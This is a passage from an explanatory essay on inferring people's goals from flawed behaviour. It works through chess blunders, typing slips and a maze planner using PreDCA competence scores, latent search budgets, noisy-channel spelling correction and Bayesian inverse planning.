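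The penalty for adding the rule counts only once, as with the clause about paid losses, so a second hundred positions with ten more traps would roughly double the gain.

### Putting search into the baseline

The uniform baseline gives this result because almost none of its policies look ahead. A player who moves at random is extremely unlikely to make exactly these errors in exactly these positions, whereas any player who looks only two moves ahead will make them.

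Under a simplicity baseline, programs that look ahead are common. Suppose the program "search n moves ahead and play the best-looking move" takes S bits, plus n bits to state the depth, so each extra move of depth halves its probability. Every such program of depth two or more does at least as well at winning as our player. Together these programs have probability 2⁻ˢ × (1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2⁻ˢ × 1/2. Only the program of depth exactly two also falls into all the three-move traps, and it has probability 2⁻ˢ × 1/4. The rival goal therefore gains only one bit, and its extra rule takes far more than one bit to state. Including programs that choose moves in other ways would change these figures, but under a simplicity baseline a wrong goal gains at most about as many bits as its extra rule takes to state.

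Like ADAM, though, this baseline gives little credit for hard tasks. The goal "win" has to include the rules of chess, and a search program is not much longer than those rules, so the net score for "win" is close to zero. A player who sees ten moves ahead scores only 8 bits more than one who sees two.

Kosoy's 2020 complexity measure avoids this because it counts computation as well as program length. Written as a formula, the cost of a policy is

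C = L + a·log₂T + b·M + c·log₂T′ + d·M′

where L is the length of the program, T and M are the time and memory for running the policy, T′ and M′ are those for producing it, and a to d are prices, with the price of program length fixed at 1. A player who works out an endgame at the board pays through T, one who worked it out in years of study pays through T′, and one who was simply handed a long list of answers pays through L.

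The baseline then gives each policy a weight of 2⁻ᶜ. Let a be 1 and the other three coefficients 0, so that doubling the computation for a move lowers the weight as much as adding one bit to the program. With 30 legal moves, a full search examines about 30ⁿ positions to see n moves ahead, so each extra move of depth is equivalent to 4.9 more bits of program. The table compares our player's competence scores under the three baselines. The last two rows include only search programs, and the last row omits a constant that is the same for both goals.

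| Baseline | "Win" | "Win, but fall into three-move traps" | Gain for the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 256.5 bits | 348.0 bits | 91.5 bits |
| Simplicity | S + 1 | S + 2 | 1 bit |
| Simplicity, with a price on time | S + 11.8 | S + 11.8 | 0.02 bits |

The wrong goal now gains almost nothing, because the deeper searches that avoid the traps have become so expensive that they hardly add to the share for "win". Looking further ahead also earns real credit. Somebody who sees ten moves ahead scores 47 bits more than somebody who sees two. (Human players prune most lines, so 30ⁿ overstates their work.)

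A competence score therefore depends on how heavily computation is penalised. With no penalty, a short program can play perfect chess if it runs for long enough, so good play is poor evidence of competence. With a heavy penalty, good play is hard to achieve without a large total penalty, so the same moves earn a higher score. Kosoy believes that raising the penalty can lower a score by at most a constant, so an agent that scores very high under a light penalty also does so under a heavy one. She suggests measuring intelligence by the lowest penalty at which no program with a finite total penalty could match the agent's policy. People would fail that test at any penalty, since some program can always play chess as well as a person, but they can still be given a graded score.

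She also penalises goals for the computation needed to evaluate them. Evaluating the rival goal means checking whether the player fell into a three-move trap, which takes a three-move search of about 27,000 positions and adds nearly 15 bits when the penalty weight is 1. Evaluating "win" takes only the rules for recognising checkmate.

These penalties also change what someone would do with an inferred goal. Kosoy hopes to observe the best policy available with a small amount of computation, then produce the best policy for the same goal with more computation. For our player, that means looking three moves ahead and avoiding the traps. An assistant that inferred the rival goal would deliberately walk into them.

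### Inferring where the search stopped

Kosoy doesn't specify the penalties for computation, and nobody knows how large the penalty for a minute of thought is for a particular person. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) estimates both the goal and the amount of thinking from the behaviour.

1. Choose an anytime algorithm for the task, which is one that improves its answer step by step and can give a usable answer whenever it stops. Each step must follow from the last with a fixed amount of work.
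2. For a candidate goal, which they express as a reward function R, run the algorithm and note which action it would choose if it stopped after one step, two steps, and so on.
3. Assume that a person draws a budget β before each action, from a distribution η that describes that person or group, and stops when the budget runs out. The probability of action a in situation s is then P(a | s) = Σ p(β | η) × π(a | s; R, β), where the sum runs over all budgets and π is the algorithm's choice at that budget.
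4. Adjust R and η together until the observed actions are as probable as possible.

Trying every budget sounds expensive, but one run to the largest budget passes through all the smaller ones on the way.

The usual alternative is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × R(s, a)), and β now measures how reliably the person picks better options. Jacob and colleagues object that this probability depends only on how good the action is, and not on how hard that is to work out. They imagine an agent in a maze that goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to reach. When the route to the orange star is just as long but harder to find, the agent goes to the blue one. The value of each route is unchanged, so a Boltzmann model cannot explain the switch, but a model of limited search can. An observer who knows the limit can also help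 the agent by giving a hint at the first turn.

For the hurried chess player, suppose a holding move is worth 1 and a losing move 0. If the goal is "win", the best-fitting Boltzmann model gives each holding move played a probability of 0.3 and each blunder played 0.1/27, so the whole record has a probability of about 2⁻²³⁷. If the goal is "win, but fall into three-move traps", the trap moves are certain and each holding move has a probability of one third, so the record has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁴³. The wrong goal fits better by 94 bits, almost the same margin as under the uniform baseline. If the model includes a latent budget of two moves, the trap moves are also certain under the goal "win", and the record's probability is again about 2⁻¹⁴³. Specifying this budget out of, say, 20 possibilities takes 4.3 bits, compared with 40 for the trap rule, so the right goal is now favoured.

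Regan's experience suggests a weakness in step 3. He tried giving each player in his rating model a habitual search depth with some random variation, but the fits were unstable. He concluded that depth "is not primarily a human property", since features of the position affect how far people look before they are satisfied. A model that draws a new budget for each move regardless of the position leaves out this effect, unless the researcher first sorts the situations by difficulty.

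### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. Only two of them involve inferring a goal.

| Task | Whose behaviour | Goal | Accuracy with inferred budget | Accuracy of the comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Simulated agents | Inferred: the rewards of five exits | 44% | 20% |
| Colours | People describing colours | Inferred: the colour the speaker meant | 84.0% by skill, 82.7% by difficulty | 83.9% by skill, 83.5% by difficulty |
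| Chess | Online players | Given: winning | 44.17% by rating | 43.77% by rating |

The maze experiment used five agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. Each agent looked as far ahead as its budget allowed, used the distances and rewards of the exits to estimate the value of the places it could reach, and favoured the direction that led to the best one. The fitted budgets matched the true ones almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann parameter hardly differed between agents. The table shows how accurately each model predicted an agent's next step. Models with a fixed search depth of 0 and 20 were right 5 and 16 per cent of the time. A random guess among four directions would be right at least a quarter of the time, so every model except the latent budget one did worse than guessing, presumably because they had learned the wrong rewards.

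The budget model was still wrong more often than right, and Jacob and colleagues attributed its errors entirely to mistakes in the inferred rewards. Since the rewards are the goal, the experiment recovered the agents' limits much better than their goals. The conditions were also ideal, because the agents followed the algorithm that the model assumed. None of the routes came from people, although MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior* described the result as inferring "someone's navigation goals from prior routes".

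The language task used data from people playing 948 games, with 46,994 rounds in total. In each round, a speaker saw three colours and described one of them so that a listener could pick it out. A speaker who considers the listener might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a more obvious purple. The budget here is the number of steps of such reasoning, in which the speaker thinks about the listener, who thinks about the speaker, and so on. The fitted budgets were plausible. The weakest players spoke literally, and stronger ones sometimes reasoned about the listener. When the researchers sorted the rounds by difficulty, this reasoning appeared only in the hardest ones.

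The budgets hardly helped to identify the colour, though. A model that took every description literally was right 83.3 per cent of the time, and fitting budgets by difficulty lowered the accuracy. This is the only one of the three experiments that infers what real people meant, and knowing how far they had thought ahead improved the accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

For chess, Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wanted to win and fitted only the budgets, meaning the number of positions the search algorithm explores. The algorithm was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time and focuses on the promising ones. They trained a neural network on about 6 million moves from the website Lichess to estimate which moves people tend to play and who is likely to win. A second set of about 75,000 moves included the players' ratings (800 to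 1000, 1400 to 1600 or 2000 to 2200) and the time control, which ranged from games expected to last under half a minute to games of 25 minutes or more.

The inferred search was longer for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents, and for games with more time. The fitting did not force this pattern, so it is good evidence that the search budget measures something like thought. The model predicted moves only slightly better than a comparison model that keeps the search fixed and fits how closely a player follows first instincts. A model with no search predicted 42.06 per cent of moves correctly. The test set had about 12,000 moves, so chance alone could shift each accuracy figure by about 0.45 points. That is as large as the gap between the first two models, although testing both on the same moves makes the comparison somewhat more reliable.

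The choice of algorithm also determines which mistakes the model can explain. Ramanujan and colleagues found that a basic form of Monte Carlo tree search recognised level-3 traps but generally missed those at levels 5 and 7. Even after exploring ten times as many positions as an exhaustive search needed to find the trap, it rated the lost position as nearly equal. A larger budget would not have stopped such a player from falling into traps. A trained network guides the version in the chess experiment, which may do better, but its budget is not a search depth like the one in my two-move example.

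### Watching the clock

Most of the later chess models predict moves and take the goal as given. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built a program called Allie that searches longer in positions where it expects a person to think longer. In 7,483 online games against 2,412 people, its strength differed from its opponents' by 49 rating points on average. The researchers' accuracy tests excluded moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock, to avoid "random moves made due to being low on time". *Otter* (2026) predicts a player's next move from the time remaining and the last 20 moves.

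Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, show that moves made in a hurry are partly predictable. They trained two otherwise similar networks on 1.8 billion positions, but only one was given the clock times. When players had less than 5 per cent of their starting time left, they blundered on 11.6 per cent of moves, compared with 11.4 per cent for the network with the clock and 9.5 per cent for the one without. When the researchers gave the first network the same positions with a false clock showing plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0 per cent. So in these positions the clock accounts for about a fifth of that network's blunders, and the difficulty of the positions for most of the rest, which agrees with what Anderson and colleagues found in endgames.

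Other successors study the person's limits rather than the goal. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people with limited memory instead of limited search. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) designs tasks that reveal how a person plans. Work on planners with a limited search budget in puzzles does infer goals, as does *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which treats someone demonstrating a task as a planner of limited ability and looks for an intention, written as a Python program, that would explain the demonstration.

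The clock could help an observer infer goals in chess too, because it changes how well a player can search without changing what the player wants. Someone who wanted to fall into three-move traps would do so at least as reliably with more time, since the traps would be easier to recognise. Real players make fewer mistakes with more time. Biswas and Regan's crossover depth is greater when players have time to spare, and the blunder rate of Dziwniel and Lu's network falls from 8.8 per cent with 2 per cent of the time left to 5.2 per cent with a full clock. The trap goal fits this pattern only if it is limited to times when the player is in a hurry. Under a uniform baseline, adding that condition could still improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity, because random movers would almost never show the pattern. The condition adds nothing for an observer who already expects people to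 look less far ahead when they are short of time.

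## A typist who hits the wrong keys

Spelling correctors infer what people meant from what they typed, and a method from around 1990 is still in use. *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model* (Kernighan, Church and Gale, 1990) treats a misspelling as a correct word that noise changed on its way to the keyboard. The model assumes that typists know which word they want, so every error comes from the noise.

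For a typed string x, the corrector gives each word w that the typist might have meant the score

P(w) × P(x | w)

and picks the word with the highest score. P(w) is the prior probability of the word, which can be as simple as how common it is. P(x | w) is the probability that someone who wanted w would type x. The corrector usually considers only words that differ from x by one slip, meaning one letter added, left out or replaced, or two neighbouring letters swapped. Damerau found in 1964 that such single slips make up more than 80 per cent of typing errors, as *LipSpell* (2026) recounts.

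### One mistyped word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, work through the misspelling "acress". They take word frequencies from a corpus of about 404 million words and slip probabilities from counts by Kernighan and colleagues. For example, the probability of leaving out the "t" in "actress" is the number of times people typed "c" for "ct", divided by the number of times "ct" occurs.

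| Intended word | Slip | Probability of the slip | Probability of the word | Product, in billionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | "e" for "o" | 0.0000093 | 0.000299 | 2.8 |
| actress | "t" left out | 0.000117 | 0.0000231 | 2.7 |
| acres | extra "s", in either of two places | 0.0000321 and 0.0000342 | 0.0000318 | 2.1 |
| access | "r" for "c" | 0.000000209 | 0.0000916 | 0.019 |
| caress | "ca" swapped | 0.00000164 | 0.0000017 | 0.0028 |
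| cress | extra "a" | 0.00000144 | 0.000000544 | 0.0008 |

"Across" is about 13 times as common as "actress", but a typist is about 13 times less likely to type "acress" when they mean "across" than when they mean "actress". The two words are therefore almost equally probable as the intended word, with "across" slightly ahead. But the string came from a sentence about a "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour" had defined her, so the intended word was "actress".

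The corrector needs a prior that accounts for the neighbouring words. In a corpus of American English, "whose" follows "actress" about 170 times as often as it follows "across". Combined with the slip probabilities, this favours "actress" by about 2,100 to 1. The error is the same, but the observer now knows more about what a person writing this sentence would want to say.

Kernighan and colleagues had no list of misspellings paired with the intended words, so they estimated people's errors and intentions together. They began by treating all slips as equally likely and corrected a set of misspellings. They then counted the slips that the corrections implied and repeated the process with the new counts. Jacob and colleagues later estimated search budgets and rewards together.

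The answer also depends on how often the typist makes mistakes. "Thew" is a real but rare word for muscular strength, so someone who types "two of thew" may have meant it. If people mistype 5 per cent of words, "the" is about 35 times as likely as "thew" to be the intended word. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a low enough error rate would make "thew" more likely. If the probability of each slip falls in proportion to the error rate, this happens when people mistype fewer than about one word in 670. A corrector that doesn't allow for the chance that the typist meant what they typed will wrongly change unusual names and rare words, so the better systems change a real word only when the alternative is more likely by some margin.

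Recent spelling correctors have much better priors but still use the two-part score. *Mixture of Small and Large Models for Chinese Spelling Check* (2025) describes one that scores each candidate sentence by adding its log probability under a large language model to the log probability that someone intending it would type the observed sentence.

### How often people hit the wrong key

Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) report the largest measurements in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*. They asked 168,960 volunteers on a website to memorise and type 15 sentences each, as quickly and accurately as they could. The finished sentences differed from the originals by 1.17 per cent of characters on average. The volunteers had already fixed most of their errors, and 6.3 per cent of all keypresses were Backspace or Delete.

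For 783 of the volunteers, the researchers also counted errors by type, including corrected ones. Wrong letters were the most common, at 1.65 per cent, followed by missing letters at 0.80 per cent and extra letters at 0.67 per cent. The slowest tenth of typists hit the wrong letter 3.72 per cent of the time, compared with 0.84 per cent for the fastest tenth. The volunteers came from a site that offers typing tests and courses, and 72 per cent had taken a typing course, so they were probably better typists than average. On phones, 37,370 volunteers had an uncorrected error rate of 2.3 per cent, according to *How do people type on mobile devices* (2019).

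### Twenty slips in a thousand keystrokes

Kosoy's competence score doesn't need slip probabilities. Suppose someone wants to type an English text of 1,000 letters on a keyboard with 26 keys and no space bar. They hit the wrong key 20 times, at random places, which is a realistic error rate of 2 per cent, and correct nothing.

Let the utility of a typed text be the number of letters that match the intended text. This gives partial credit, as in the walk through the wood. Matching letter by letter works here because every error replaces one letter with another. A missing letter would shift all the letters after it out of place, which is why Dhakal and colleagues measured errors by the smallest number of edits needed to turn the typed text into the intended one.

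Under a uniform baseline, all 26¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts are equally likely. The share that match the intended text in at least 980 places is

Σ C(1000, k) × 25ᵏ / 26¹⁰⁰⁰, for k from 0 to 20

where k is the number of wrong letters and each wrong letter could be any of 25. There are about 2²³¹ such texts out of about 2⁴⁷⁰⁰, so the intended text has a competence score of about 4,470 bits.

The rival goal is to produce the exact transcript, slips included. Only the typed text fully meets this goal, so the goal scores the full 4,700 bits, 231 more than the intended text. But describing the transcript means describing the intended text and then listing the slips. It takes 138 bits to specify which 20 of the 1,000 places are wrong, and 93 to specify which of the 25 wrong letters appears in each. The list's 231 bits exactly cancel the transcript's lead, because both figures measure the number of ways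 to get 20 letters wrong. The description must also include the number of slips, which puts the intended text ahead by a few bits. This near tie holds for random errors in general, not just for typing.

This inference works only if the intended text is much simpler than a random one. If the typist were copying 1,000 random letters, the intended text would take as many bits to describe as the transcript, and assuming no slips would give a description 231 bits shorter. That seems reasonable, since an observer who sees only random letters can't tell which of them are slips.

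### A habit instead of chance

Now suppose the typist's only mistake is typing "teh" for "the" all ten times the word occurs. That is also 20 wrong letters. Under the uniform baseline, the intended text again scores 4,470 bits and the exact transcript 4,700, because the score depends on how many letters match, not on where the errors fall.

Describing these errors takes far fewer bits. The rule "type 'teh' for 'the'" takes six letters, or about 28 bits, plus a constant number of bits (c) for the instruction to replace one string with another. The rival goal gains 231 bits and loses a little over 28 for this description, so it leads by about 200. According to the formula, the typist almost certainly wanted to write "teh".

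This lead disappears under a simplicity baseline. If the shortest program for the intended text has K bits, a baseline policy types that text with probability about 2⁻ᴷ. Programs that type it with up to 20 specified slips also do well enough, but each must contain its list of slips, so together they add no more probability than the perfect copy. The intended text therefore gains about K bits and loses K bits. The text with "teh" in it gains about K + 28 + c bits and loses the same amount, and the transcript with random slips gains about K + 231 and loses K + 231. This assumes that no text within 20 letters of the intended one is much simpler, which should be roughly true of ordinary prose.

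| Errors | Baseline | Extra competence for the goal that includes the errors | Extra description cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random slips | Uniform | 231 bits | 231 bits | Near tie |
| "teh" ten times | Uniform | 231 bits | 28 bits + c | Wrong goal leads by about 200 bits |
| 20 random slips | Simplicity | 231 bits | 231 bits | Near tie |
| "teh" ten times | Simplicity | 28 bits + c | 28 bits + c | Near tie |

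These results come from arithmetic on an invented transcript, not from measurements or published findings. The simplicity baseline prevents the worst mistake, but it never puts the right goal clearly ahead.

### Slips that are not part of the policy

So far the 20 slips have counted as part of the typist's policy, as if that policy were "press these 1,000 keys". It is more natural to say that the typist aims for the right key and hits it 98 per cent of the time. A typist with this policy would make different slips when copying the same text again, so the particular slips in one transcript are due to chance and are not part of the policy.

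The scores change because expected utility now averages over all the transcripts the typist might have produced. On average, the typist matches the intended text in 980 places. The same policy does worse on the goal that includes the slips. In the 980 places where that goal agrees with the intended text, the typist presses the right key 98 per cent of the time, which gives 960.4 expected matches. In the other 20, a match requires one particular wrong key, which the typist hits about once in 1,250 tries, so the total is still about 960.4.

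A text does as well as that if it differs from the slipped transcript in at most 39 places, and there are about 2⁴¹⁵ such texts. Under the uniform baseline, the goal that includes the slips therefore scores about 4,286 bits, 184 fewer than the intended text. It also takes 231 more bits to describe, so the intended text leads by about 415 bits in total.

Under the simplicity baseline, a perfect copy of the intended text matches the slipped transcript in 980 places, more than 960.4. Anyone who can type the intended text therefore already does well enough on the rival goal, and listing the slips gives that goal no advantage. The list still adds 231 bits to its description, so the intended text leads by that amount.

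An observer with one transcript doesn't know the policy, though, and should be less confident than these figures suggest. The noisy-channel method gives a more realistic margin. Suppose the observer knows that the typist hits the right key 98 per cent of the time and that slips land on all wrong keys equally often. If the typist wanted the intended text, the probability of this exact transcript is 0.98⁹⁸⁰ × 0.0008²⁰, or about 2⁻²³⁴. If the typist wanted the transcript as it stands, its probability is that of typing 1,000 keys without a slip, or about 2⁻²⁹. The transcript therefore favours the rival goal by 205 bits, but that goal takes 231 more bits to describe. The intended text leads by about 26 bits, or roughly 50 million to 1, because someone who makes mistakes is unlikely to type 1,000 keys without one.

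This version fails on the habit too. If the observer assumes that all slips are independent, the rival goal gains the same 205 bits but loses only 28 + c for its rule, and leads by over 170. Spelling correctors handle such cases by putting the rule into the error model instead of the goal. *LipSpell* credits this step to Brill and Moore, who in 2000 let the error model replace whole strings of letters, such as "f" for "ph", and learned the replacements from pairs of misspelled and correct words. Such a model can learn from many other people's errors that "teh" usually means "the", information that the single transcript doesn't contain.

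### Telling chance from habit

One transcript can't show whether random-looking slips are due to chance or built into the policy. A policy that always makes these 20 slips in the same places predicts the transcript with certainty, while the 98 per cent policy gives it a probability of 2⁻²³⁴. But the fixed policy takes at least 231 more bits to describe, which roughly cancels that advantage.

A second copy of the same text shows which policy the typist is following. Under the 98 per cent policy, the typist will probably get all or nearly all of the 20 old places right and make about 20 slips elsewhere. Under the fixed policy, the same 20 slips will appear again. If they do, explaining them by chance requires another coincidence of 234 bits, while the fixed policy requires no further assumption.

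An observer without a second copy can instead use knowledge of how hands and keyboards work. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing*, built a simulated typist whose errors come from three sources. Slips are movements that go wrong, lapses are things the typist forgets to do, and mistakes come from a wrong belief, such as thinking that a typo is correct. The finger's landing points spread around the target by an amount that depends on how long the movement takes, and double taps and swapped letters become more likely as the finger speeds up. The researchers could fit the simulation to young adults, elderly people and people with Parkinson's disease, who make different kinds of errors at different rates. With such a model, an observer can recognise wrong letters as the kind a particular hand would produce by chance.

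The keyboard also gives random slips some structure. On a standard layout, a letter key has about four neighbours on average. If slips always land on a neighbour, specifying the wrong letter takes about 2 bits instead of 4.6, and the list of 20 slips becomes 53 bits shorter. Under the uniform baseline, where the goal that includes the slips still earns 231 bits, this saving would put that goal ahead if it didn't also have to include the layout. Listing 26 letters in order takes 88 bits, so this wrong goal would start to lead after about 34 slips, or 1,700 keystrokes. A long enough record would therefore mislead an observer who used a uniform baseline and treated the slips as fixed.

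Repetition shows that "teh" is a habit, but not whether the typist wants it. To find that out, we need to see the typist in other conditions. If "teh" appears only in fast typing, it is probably two finger movements in the wrong order, since a person who wanted "teh" could also type it slowly. Deleting it is even better evidence that the typist didn't want it. The volunteers in the study by Dhakal and colleagues spent about one keypress in 16 on deletions, which they would have had no reason to make if they had wanted the errors.

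Typing slowly and rereading don't expose every error. A person who believes that "dessert" is the word for a dry region will type it at any speed and leave it there when they reread the text. They may still want to spell the word correctly, and would change it if they looked in a dictionary. Their policy includes what they would do with a dictionary, so the whole policy distinguishes them from someone who likes the extra "s", even if no transcript of their typing does.

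*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* makes a similar objection on a larger scale. The critic suspects that human biases are too many and too systematic for even a very capable framework to separate from what people agree on. The "teh" example supports the critic if the baseline is uniform, because the formula gets even this trivial error wrong by 200 bits. With a simplicity baseline the result is a tie, so the observer has to look for evidence outside the transcript.

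The error rate may also be evidence about the typist's goal. Shi and colleagues point out that people can type more accurately by slowing down and checking more, and that someone who just wants to send a message quickly may not care about typos. A typist with a 2 per cent error rate may be doing very well if the goal is to produce the text quickly, but only adequately if the goal is to produce it without regard to time.

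### Copying a text is not much of a goal

The high scores under the uniform baseline don't show that the typist is much of an agent, because a printer that produced the text without errors would score 4,700 bits, 231 more than the human.

Under the simplicity baseline, both get a net score of about zero, since a program that types a fixed text is no longer than the goal "this text". ADAM gives the same result. Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that an agent's score can't be much higher than the length of the shortest program for its policy. She suggests reading the score as the number of bits in that program that contribute to the agent's agency, which is almost zero for someone copying a text.

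This would change if we asked what the text was for. A letter that gets a customer a refund may take thousands of bits to describe, while the goal "get the refund" takes far fewer, and most letters of the same length would not get the refund. The typing example leaves out this sort of goal, so it shows only how to separate an intended text from its errors, not how to infer why someone wrote it.

### "Act exactly as I do"

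A reader of a summary of PreDCA worried about uniform baselines. If the reader's brain can be specified in fewer bits than the number of actions they take, PreDCA's formula seems to imply that their goal is to act exactly as a copy of their brain would, with utility 1 for doing so and 0 for anything else. This is another version of the contrived goal, with the brain as its short description.

The first reader was right to include the brain, because the contrived goal needs a shorter way to generate the actions than a list of them. Another reader replied that this condition isn't necessary, arguing that each further action adds only one symbol to the description of the goal but makes the goal several times harder to satisfy by chance, so the weight on it should grow without limit. But each key in a bare list adds 4.7 bits to the description and only 4.7 bits of evidence for the goal, so the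 weight doesn't grow. The same was true of the list of the walker's ten turns, where each turn added as much to the description as to the evidence.

Suppose the typist copies whatever text is on the screen, so that one short goal covers any number of pages. That goal scores about 4.47 bits per keystroke. The contrived goal "act exactly as I do" scores 4.70, or 0.23 more, if a copy of the brain would reproduce every slip. If it took a billion bits to specify the brain (an invented figure), the contrived goal would take the lead after about 4.3 billion keystrokes, which is about 32 years of nonstop typing at the average speed that Dhakal and colleagues measured. But Kosoy's formula scores the whole policy, including what the typist would do with every text that could ever appear on the screen. A whole policy contains far more choices than anyone makes in a lifetime, so it easily passes that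 threshold.

The worry is therefore correct for a uniform baseline, provided that the brain determines every slip. If the slips are random, a copy of the brain can't predict them, so the contrived goal takes a billion more bits to describe without predicting the typing any better. If the errors all come from habits like "teh", a few short rules predict them as well as a copy of the brain does. The inferred goal is then "copy the text, with these habits", which is less absurd than "act exactly as I do" but still wrong.

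The second reader also gave the solution, a simplicity baseline. The contrived goal can then score at most about the billion bits needed to describe it, however many keystrokes we count.

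## A planner who gets stuck in a puzzle

A bad plan, unlike a typing error that can be corrected, may put a goal permanently out of reach, but an onlooker can often still tell what the goal was. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that makes this kind of inference. The researchers tested it on Doors, Keys & Gems, a puzzle in which a player walks through a maze to collect a red, yellow or blue gem. Locked doors block some routes, and each key works only once.

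In one example, the player wants the blue gem. It picks up a key and walks past the door that leads to the red gem. It could now collect two more keys that it will need from the bottom of the maze. Instead, on move 19, it turns towards the first of the doors that block the way to the blue gem, and on move 21 it unlocks that door with its only key. Another locked door lies ahead, and the player can no longer reach any of the three gems.

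### A search that stops early

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain this failure with a model of how the player plans.

1. The player has one goal, which comes from a list with a prior probability for each entry.
2. It searches for a plan by examining possible future states one at a time. It stops when it finds the goal or when its search budget runs out. The budget is the number of states it may examine, and it is random.
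3. It carries out the plan that leads to the last state it examined, even if that state is only part of the way to the goal.
4. When the plan runs out, or when something unforeseen happens, the player draws a new budget and searches again from where it is.

The budget follows a negative binomial distribution. In effect, the player has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to give up at each point in the search, and stops the second time this happens. The average budget is 38 states. About one search in ten ends before the tenth state, and about one in thirty goes beyond the hundredth.

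The player doesn't examine states in a random order. For each state s it adds the cost of getting there, c(s), to an estimate of the remaining distance, h(s), and it picks the next state to examine with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−(c(s) + h(s)) / γ)

where γ sets how random the search is. At the researchers' usual setting of γ = 0.1, a state that looks one step worse than another is about 22,000 times less likely to be picked.

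The mistake comes from h(s), which measures the distance through the maze as if every door were open, so the squares behind the first door look close to the blue gem and the two keys look like a detour. If the budget runs out before the search has corrected for this, the player heads for the door.

Here the player carries out its plan faithfully, and any error comes from the plan, whereas in a Boltzmann model it comes from the choice of each move. Jacob and colleagues use a similar idea in their latent inference budgets, but they estimate the distribution of budgets from behaviour, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fix it in advance.

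### Many guesses at once

To infer the goal exactly, an observer would have to add up the probabilities of every plan the player might have made for every goal. There are far too many plans to do this, so the researchers approximate the sum with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). SIPS uses a collection of guesses, called particles, each of which pairs one possible goal with one possible plan.

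1. Draw the goals of the particles from the prior. For this puzzle the researchers used 30 particles per gem. The plans are empty at first.
2. When the player moves, check whether each particle's plan already covers this moment. If it does, leave it alone. If it doesn't, run the planner from the model, with a random budget, to extend it.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation if that particle's plan were the real one. The model allows for slightly blurred observations, so a particle that puts the player one square from its true position stays in the collection, but its weight falls by a factor of about 3,000, or 11.5 bits.
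4. When a few particles hold nearly all the weight, resample, which means copying the heavy particles and dropping the light ones.
5. After resampling, try changes to the particles. One kind of change gives a particle a new goal that is close to the player's current position. Another goes back to roughly the point where the particle's plan and the player's route diverged, and plans again from there.

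At any moment, the probability that a gem is the goal is the share of the total weight held by particles with that goal.

Step 2 avoids most of the computation. A typical program for inverse reinforcement learning must solve the whole maze for each gem before interpreting the first move, but SIPS plans only as far ahead as its imagined players do. Step 5 is needed to interpret failed plans, because very few of the original particles will have made the same mistake as the player. But it is slow and hard to tune, so the researchers left it out of their large accuracy tests.

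### From the first key to the locked door

When the player picks up its first key, SIPS still gives all three gems a substantial probability. The red gem becomes unlikely when the player walks past its door, because most particles with that goal would have used the key there. When the player ignores the two keys at the bottom and turns towards the blue gem's door, the blue gem becomes the most likely goal. It remains the most likely after move 21, although the player can no longer get it.

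A bad move can be good evidence for a goal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the player is equally likely to want blue or yellow just before the turn. Among the particles with blue as the goal, 30 per cent have a plan that goes straight to the door, and the others have one that fetches the keys first. Among those with yellow as the goal, 2 per cent have a plan that goes to the door. If the player then goes to the door, the probability of blue rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), or 94 per cent. It rises because the mistake, though unlikely for a player who wanted blue, was much less likely for one who wanted yellow.

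The researchers compared SIPS with two older methods. One is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with a Boltzmann model. For each gem, it computes the value of every state, which falls by 10 per cent for each step between the player and the gem. At the setting used for this example, a player 20 steps from its gem is only about 1.1 times as likely to step towards it as away from it, while a player 5 steps away is nearly twice as likely. A single step is therefore weak evidence about distant goals, and the method tends to favour whichever gem is near.

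The other method, plan recognition as planning, measures how far the player has strayed from the shortest route to each gem. It treats a plan's probability as proportional to exp(−β × extra steps) and assumes that the player can still reach every goal on the list.

| Method | Move 19: the player turns towards the blue gem's door | Move 21: the player spends its only key |
|---|---|---|
| SIPS | Blue is most likely | Blue remains most likely |
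| Inverse reinforcement learning | Red is most likely | Red remains most likely, and nothing changes after that |
| Plan recognition as planning | Blue gains nothing | All three gems are equally likely |

Inverse reinforcement learning gets no more information from the player's moves once no gem is reachable, because every move then has the same value for every goal. Plan recognition as planning even treats the red gem as a possible goal again after ruling it out. In another example of failure, the player shuts itself off from the blue gem but can still reach the yellow one, and this method infers that the player wanted the yellow gem.

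The methods also differ when the player recovers from its mistake. In one example the player passes a key that it needs, opens a door, and then goes back for the key. SIPS favours the yellow gem until the player turns back, then switches to blue. Inverse reinforcement learning keeps a high probability on yellow, because players in its model often undo a step by chance. Plan recognition as planning is also slow to switch, because after the detour every route to the blue gem is much longer than the shortest one.

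The average probabilities given by people who watched this example had a correlation of 0.99 with those of SIPS and 0.80 with those of inverse reinforcement learning. Over ten examples, six of them with detours or failures, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.51. The exact figures are uncertain because this was a small pilot, with eight people according to the article and five according to its supplement, but the gap between the two methods is wide.

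### Accuracy and speed

For larger tests, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used the gem puzzle and three other tasks. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger to one of three places. In Block Words, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, an attacker carries out one of 20 sets of attacks on a group of servers.

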